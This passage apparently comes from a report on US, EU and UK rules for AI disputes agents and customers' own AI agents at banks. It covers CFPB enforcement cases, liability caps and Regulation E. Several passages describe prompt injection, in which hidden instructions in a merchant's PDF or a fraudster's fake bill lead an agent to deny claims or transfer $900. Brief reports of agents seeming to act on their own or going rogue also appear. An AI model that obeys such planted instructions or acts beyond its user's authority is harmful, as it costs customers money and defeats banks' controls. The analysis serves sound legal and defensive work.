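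| US federal incident rule | The bank determines that an incident meets the rule's threshold | As soon as possible, within 36 hours |
| New York's Part 500 | The bank determines that a reportable cybersecurity incident has occurred | Within 72 hours |
| GDPR, and the UK's version | The bank learns of a personal data breach that could put people at risk | Within 72 hours |
| British financial supervisors | The bank learns of a matter with serious regulatory impact | Immediately |

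The US federal rule covers an incident, whether or not it is an attack, only if it has seriously disrupted the bank's operations or its service to a material share of its customers, or is reasonably likely to do so. At the fictional bank, a poisoned note that affected 25 disputes would almost certainly not meet this threshold, but an attack that changed all 2 million customers' records clearly would.

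The rule also requires vendors to notify a bank as soon as possible about an incident that seriously disrupts their service for four hours or more. A vendor could argue that an agent that stays online but denies valid claims has not disrupted the service. The bank should therefore add a contract term that requires notice of other specific events, such as any change to the wrong customer's record.

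The regimes differ most clearly in how they treat leaks. If the agent sends the shop a customer's other addresses, this is a personal data breach under the GDPR, and the bank must report it within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put the customer at risk. Under US federal guidance, a bank should tell its supervisor about unauthorised access to sensitive customer information, but an address counts as sensitive only together with something like an account or social security number. An American bank might therefore not have to report the same leak.

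### The regimes side by side

In the table, "binding" means a legal duty covers the agent, even if it was written for ordinary software. "Silence" means the regime doesn't address the control. A bank that works across borders could sensibly design to the strictest entries, since an agent built to DORA's standards on access and logging would also meet much of what New York requires. No regime in the table has a binding rule on how accurate a disputes agent must be before it changes a customer's record.

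| Regime | Access control | Approval by a person | Logging | Testing | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Binding | Guidance | Guidance | Binding for security, guidance for the agent's decisions | Binding |
| New York | Binding | Silence | Binding | Binding for security | Binding |
| FINRA's report (brokers only) | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance | Silence on agents |
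| EU | Binding | Binding for decisions with serious effects | Binding | Binding for important systems | Binding |
| UK | Binding in general terms | Binding right to a review of serious decisions | Binding in general terms | Binding for resilience, guidance for models | Binding |
| Singapore | Binding | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance | Binding |

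## Who is liable when an agent gets it wrong?

If the fictional bank's agent wrongly denies the $480 claim, the customer can hold the bank liable. Regulation E requires the bank that holds her account to investigate, with no exception for work the bank gives to a program or a vendor. She also isn't liable if the agent mistakenly moves money out of her account. Under the rule's official commentary, customers aren't liable for mistaken transfers by a bank's employee, and a bank could hardly argue that its software should be treated more leniently.

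Two US enforcement cases show what can happen when automation gets in the way of an investigation. Neither involved an AI agent.

### A fraud filter in place of an investigation

In 2020, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states onto prepaid debit cards. Claims of unauthorised payments surged that summer. Some cardholders were victims of identity theft, but many criminals also filed false claims, according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*.

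Before 28 September 2020, the bank's investigation of a claim could include comparing the payment's location with the customer's home, checking cash-machine camera footage and contacting the customer. On that date, the bank introduced an automated fraud filter with three indicators. If a claim met any of them, the bank denied it without further investigation and usually froze the account.

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) reports that Bank of America had denied about 188,000 claims this way by June 2021. The fictional bank, which denies 1,000 claims a day, would reach that number in about six months. Bank of America also ran the filter over more than 11,000 California claims it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. Customers went weeks or months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

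In an internal presentation that September, the bank called a detailed review of accounts "unmanageable" because of the volume. The CFPB still found that the bank had broken Regulation E, which requires a reasonable investigation, including at least a review of the bank's own records. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings. It may no longer deny claims on these cards based "solely" on the results of an automated fraud filter.

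A bank with a disputes agent faces the same duty, so it can't excuse a wrong denial by citing a volume of 5,000 disputes a day. It should also be wary of using a new model to review closed cases and reverse old credits. The CFPB classed Bank of America's reversals as abusive, a separate violation from its poor investigations.

But unlike the filter, a disputes agent can read the merchant's file and compare the purchase with the customer's history, which is much closer to an investigation. The ban on relying solely on a filter also applies only to Bank of America's unemployment benefit cards. A bank could therefore argue that a well-tested agent may deny a claim without a person's approval. That argument would be weak if the agent denied every claim in which the courier's record named the customer's street, because it would then work much like a filter with one indicator.

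### Disputes that never reached the bank

Goldman Sachs and Apple launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Apple designed the screens on which customers reported problems, and Goldman was supposed to investigate them. As a credit card, the Apple Card came under Regulation Z.

In June 2020, Apple began sending customers who reported certain kinds of problem a link to a second form asking for more information. If a customer didn't complete it, Apple didn't forward the dispute to Goldman Sachs, which issued the Apple Card. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Apple describes tens of thousands of disputes lost in this way, although the customers' first messages already counted as legal notice of a billing error. Neither company investigated these disputes or contacted the customers again.

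Goldman also mishandled disputes it did receive. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Goldman, the bank sent about 157,000 acknowledgements and 145,000 letters about outcomes late or not at all. Four days before the launch, its board heard in a presentation that the disputes system was "not fully ready". The contract put pressure on Goldman to launch anyway, because Apple could seek $25 million for each 90-day delay Goldman caused.

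Apple said it strongly disagreed with the CFPB's account of its conduct, Banking Dive reports. Apple called the problems inadvertent and said it had worked with Goldman to fix them quickly.

A disputes agent could easily repeat the mistake with the second form. Suppose it asks a customer which of two charges she means and closes the case when she doesn't answer. If her first message gave the bank enough to identify the error, the legal deadline is still running. Ordinary code should therefore pass every unanswered case to a member of staff. An agent might also lose disputes irregularly, which would be harder to trace than the fixed rule by which Apple's form lost them. To find them, the bank would have to compare the customer messages it received with the cases it opened.

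Other banks could adopt a remedy from the Goldman order, which requires Goldman to credit the full disputed amount if it fails to acknowledge a billing error in time. Both companies also had to test important changes to their handling of disputes before introducing them.

### The penalties and what remains of the orders

| Company | Fines | Repayment to customers | Status of the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
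| Bank of America | 100 million dollars to the CFPB and 125 million to the OCC | Hundreds of millions of dollars | The OCC ended its order in June 2026. The CFPB had not announced an end to its own by late that month |
| Goldman Sachs | 45 million dollars | At least 19.8 million dollars | The CFPB had not announced an end to it by late July 2026 |
| Apple | 25 million dollars | None | The CFPB ended it on 22 September 2025 |

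The Apple and Goldman fines also punished misleading marketing of instalment plans, so they don't show what the disputes failures alone would have cost.

The CFPB's order against Bank of America normally runs for five years, until July 2027. Hill (2026), in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*, confirms that the OCC ended its order on benefit cards. When the CFPB released Apple from its order, it also waived any alleged breaches, according to the CFPB's case page, *Apple Inc*. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* reports that Apple had faced five years of monitoring and left after less than one.

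Ending an order early suggests that a bank can expect less federal pressure over a faulty agent than it would have faced in 2022, although it doesn't refund the fine or change Regulation E.

Customers can still sue under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E. A customer who wins an individual case can recover her actual loss, an additional 100 to 1,000 dollars, and her legal costs. A court can triple the actual loss if the bank gave no provisional credit within 10 business days and either didn't investigate in good faith or had no reasonable basis for its denial. The 480 dollars would then become 1,440. This is another reason to use ordinary code to give customers credit when their deadline is about to pass.

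The Act also gives the bank a defence if it made an unintentional error despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it. A bank that had tested its agent on thousands of closed cases could argue this defence much more convincingly than one that had relied on a vendor's advertised 98 percent accuracy.

### Dividing the loss between bank, vendor and model provider

The customer usually has no contract with the company that sold the bank its agent, or with the developer of the language model inside it. She therefore claims compensation from the bank, which then tries to recover the money under its contract with the seller. That contract may include an indemnity (a promise to reimburse certain losses) and a cap on the total the seller must pay.

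Suppose a vendor's faulty update doubles the share of disputes the fictional bank's agent denies, from 20 to 40 percent. Reviewers don't catch the extra denials, and staff notice after 11 days. Of 55,000 disputes, the bank has wrongly denied 11,000. At 480 dollars each, it owes customers 5.28 million dollars. The vendor's contract with the bank caps its liability at 2 million dollars, and the model provider's contract with the vendor has a cap of 100,000 dollars. If the model was at fault and both companies pay up to their caps, the loss falls like this:

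| Company | Pays out | Recovers | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 5.28 million dollars to customers | 2 million dollars from the vendor | 3.28 million dollars |
| Vendor | 2 million dollars to the bank | 100,000 dollars from the model provider | 1.9 million dollars |
| Model provider | 100,000 dollars to the vendor | Nothing | 100,000 dollars |

In this invented example, the vendor whose model failed bears about 2 percent of the loss. The bank could negotiate a higher cap, or an exception to the cap for leaked customer data and duplicate credits. It could also make the vendor pay for deciding the 11,000 claims again. But a promise to pay 5 million dollars is worth little if the vendor is too small to afford it, so the bank should also ask about the vendor's insurance.

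A contract can't remove the customer's claim against the bank, and the bank can't always use one to pass on a fine. Under the 2022 order, Bank of America may not recover the CFPB's $100 million penalty from anyone else, whether through insurance or an indemnity.

A regulator can also pursue a vendor directly. The CFPB treated Apple as a "service provider" because it provided a material service to Goldman and helped design and operate the Apple Card. A vendor whose agent takes in disputes, classifies them and writes to customers has a similar role.

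A model provider could more easily resist such a claim, because the same law excludes companies that only supply support services of a kind sold to businesses generally. The provider could argue that a language model used by law firms, shops and hospitals is such a service. This argument would be weaker if the provider had adapted the model to one bank's disputes. The Apple case doesn't settle the question, because Apple built the part of the product that customers used.

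To recover anything from the vendor, the bank also has to prove who caused the error. If a bank employee deleted a heading from the disputes policy, the vendor owes nothing for the wrong denials that follow. If the agent's log doesn't record the policy and model versions, the two companies may argue for months about whether the policy or the model changed.

Prompt injection makes fault harder to divide. A shop that hides instructions for the agent in a PDF is to blame, but the bank may never recover money from it. The vendor will argue that the bank gave the agent too much access, and the bank will argue that the vendor's product followed a third party's instructions. They can agree beforehand on how to divide the loss. For example, the vendor could pay if its software gets around a limit the bank has set, and the bank could pay if it set the limit too loosely.

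### Agents that customers bring themselves

Since this autumn, banks have also had to deal with agents they neither built nor bought. Meta's assistant Muse topped the app download charts in September 2026, and OpenAI released its own, Dots, a few weeks later, according to The Paypers (2026). A customer can ask such an agent to cancel a subscription or pay a bill. Some customers have given agents their bank usernames and passwords.

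An agent that logs in with the customer's password looks like the customer to the bank's systems. It can do whatever she can, and the bank has no separate record of its actions. With read-only sharing, the customer lets a company such as Plaid pass data like her balance to the agent, and the connection doesn't allow payments. Plaid sometimes holds the customer's password too, so the important difference is what the connection permits.

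In October and November 2026, several large US banks restricted password logins or changed who bears the risk. The table draws mainly on National Law Review (2026).

| Company | Agent logs in with the customer's password | Read-only data sharing |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocked. From 1 January 2027, its terms will also treat everything an agent does with access the customer gave it as authorised by her | Allowed through providers such as Plaid |
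| Citigroup | Not permitted | Limited access through certain providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Developing controlled connections that can't move money |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's own risk. Terms effective from 24 November treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by her | Allowed through approved connections |

Wells Fargo also disclaims any duty to monitor what the agents do, and reserves the right to cut off their access. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who should be liable for payments the agents make, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to authorise any transfer of money out of an account.

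The reports describe agents that contacted bank call centres or appeared to act independently of their users. IBTimes UK notes that these reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses. Schwab blocked 10 to 20 attempts a week to move clients' money, and its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the number wasn't high. Morgan Stanley has blocked outside agents too, though a source familiar with the bank said it hadn't seen rogue agents in its systems.

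### One transfer the customer did not intend

Suppose a customer of the fictional bank gives an outside agent her username and password and asks it to pay her $90 electricity bill. A fraudster has sent her a fake bill with hidden instructions. The agent reads it and transfers $900 to the fraudster's account. She tells the bank the next day.

Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the customer initiates without actual authority and that brings her no benefit. The customer received no benefit and never authorised a payment to the recipient. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave an "access device" (a card, code or other way into the account), unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. According to the official commentary, a customer who gives a family member or co-worker access and authority to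 make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority.

The bank would argue that she gave her login to the company behind the agent, which then exceeded her instructions. If that argument succeeds, the transfer doesn't count as unauthorised, and she loses the 900 dollars. The bank could also argue that the agent is only a tool, like a web browser, so she initiated the transfer herself.

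Her lawyer would answer that the fraudster initiated the transfer by deceiving the agent, and that she never gave him access to anything. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if someone obtained the access device from the customer through fraud or robbery. If the rule covers her case, she is liable for at most 50 dollars because she reported the loss within two business days, and the bank is liable for at least 850.

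Both readings have gaps. The commentary on fraud doesn't quite fit because the fraudster never obtained her password. The comparison with a family member or co-worker doesn't quite fit either, because they make their own decisions, whereas a stranger took control of the agent. The bank's reading is probably closer to the wording, though a court could reasonably decide for the customer. National Law Review reports that regulators have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying for autonomous software.

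Small changes to the facts can make the answer clearer:

| What happened | Probable result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The agent misread the bill and paid the electricity company 900 dollars instead of 90 | Not unauthorised, so she has to ask the company for the extra 810 dollars |
| A real agent followed a fraudster's hidden instructions | Open to argument |
| The "agent" was a fake app built to steal her password | Unauthorised, so the bank bears all but 50 dollars if she reports it promptly |
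| She told the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers, and it made another | Unauthorised, even if she forgot to change her password |

Because the customer's notice to the bank matters so much in the last case, the bank needs a way to act on it. National Law Review suggests that staff ask for the names of the agent and its provider, and that the bank be able to replace the customer's login details and reset her registered devices on request.

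### What the new terms can't take away

Under the new terms at JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, a customer is considered to have authorised what her agent does. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits these terms, because no agreement can waive a consumer's rights under the Act. If she gives a real agent her password and it overpays the electricity company, Regulation E probably already treats the payment as authorised, as the terms do. But the terms can't make a payment authorised if a fake agent made it with a password stolen from her.

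The hidden instructions fall between those two cases. A bank could argue that its terms show the customer knowingly gave the agent full authority. Her lawyer could reply that a clause in the terms doesn't create actual authority to pay a fraudster, so it waives her rights.

Lawyers can also disagree about whether a customer's carelessness matters. National Law Review argues that if a bank offers agents an approved connection, it could more easily claim that a customer acted unreasonably by sharing her password outside it. That argument may help the bank in a dispute over a business account, which Regulation E doesn't cover. For consumer accounts, the regulation's official commentary forbids banks to increase a customer's liability because of her negligence, even if she wrote her PIN on her card. To hold her liable, a bank would have to rely on the fact that she gave the agent access, rather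 than on her carelessness in doing so.

The terms don't remove the duty to investigate either. If the customer reports a transfer as unauthorised, the bank has to find out whether her agent was genuine, what she allowed it to do and whether she had withdrawn permission. A bank that used a program to deny every claim in which it detected an agent's login would come close to repeating Bank of America's mistake with the fraud filter.

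The customer may also have a claim against the company that runs the agent, depending on her contract with it. If that company issues its own card or access code for her bank account without an agreement with the bank, Regulation E gives the company most of a bank's duties, including resolving errors. This rule may not apply to a company that only uses her existing password.

### Security and cheap deposits

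Banks have good reasons to object to agents logging in with customers' passwords. Mother Jones reports that a senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell an agent the customer authorised from one that has gone rogue. An agent that can enter both the password and the security code also defeats the purpose of the second login check. If the bank can't see that an agent made a transfer, it can't limit the agent to small payments or easily establish afterwards who is liable.

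Critics can point out that banks also stand to lose money if agents move customers' deposits. Checking accounts pay about 0.1 percent interest on average, while the alternatives an agent might choose pay 3.3 to 5 percent. A household with $10,000 in checking earns $10 a year and could earn $330 to $500 elsewhere. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, has warned that agents could move these balances automatically. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

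JPMorgan Chase is itself testing Smart Cash, a tool that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves her money to earn more interest. The bank evidently considers automatic transfers safe enough when its own software makes them. It may have reason to treat outside agents differently, because it can test and limit its own tool, but it also decides where that tool may send the money. The Paypers reports that the bank has set no timeline for letting outside agents make payments, though the bank says it is committed to secure connections for them.

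The security argument is convincing against sharing passwords, but weaker against an approved connection that identifies the agent and uses a delegated token to limit it to small payments. Meta says it is developing a protocol, Poppy, that would signal to a company that an agent is acting for a customer. This could solve part of the identification problem, but it wouldn't determine who pays for a mistake.

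Federal rules don't settle what access banks must offer. In October 2024, the CFPB adopted a rule that required banks to share customers' data with companies the customers authorise, and barred banks from charging for this access. A federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement of the rule, and the compliance date for the largest banks, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. The CFPB sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. Whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised representative are still undecided.
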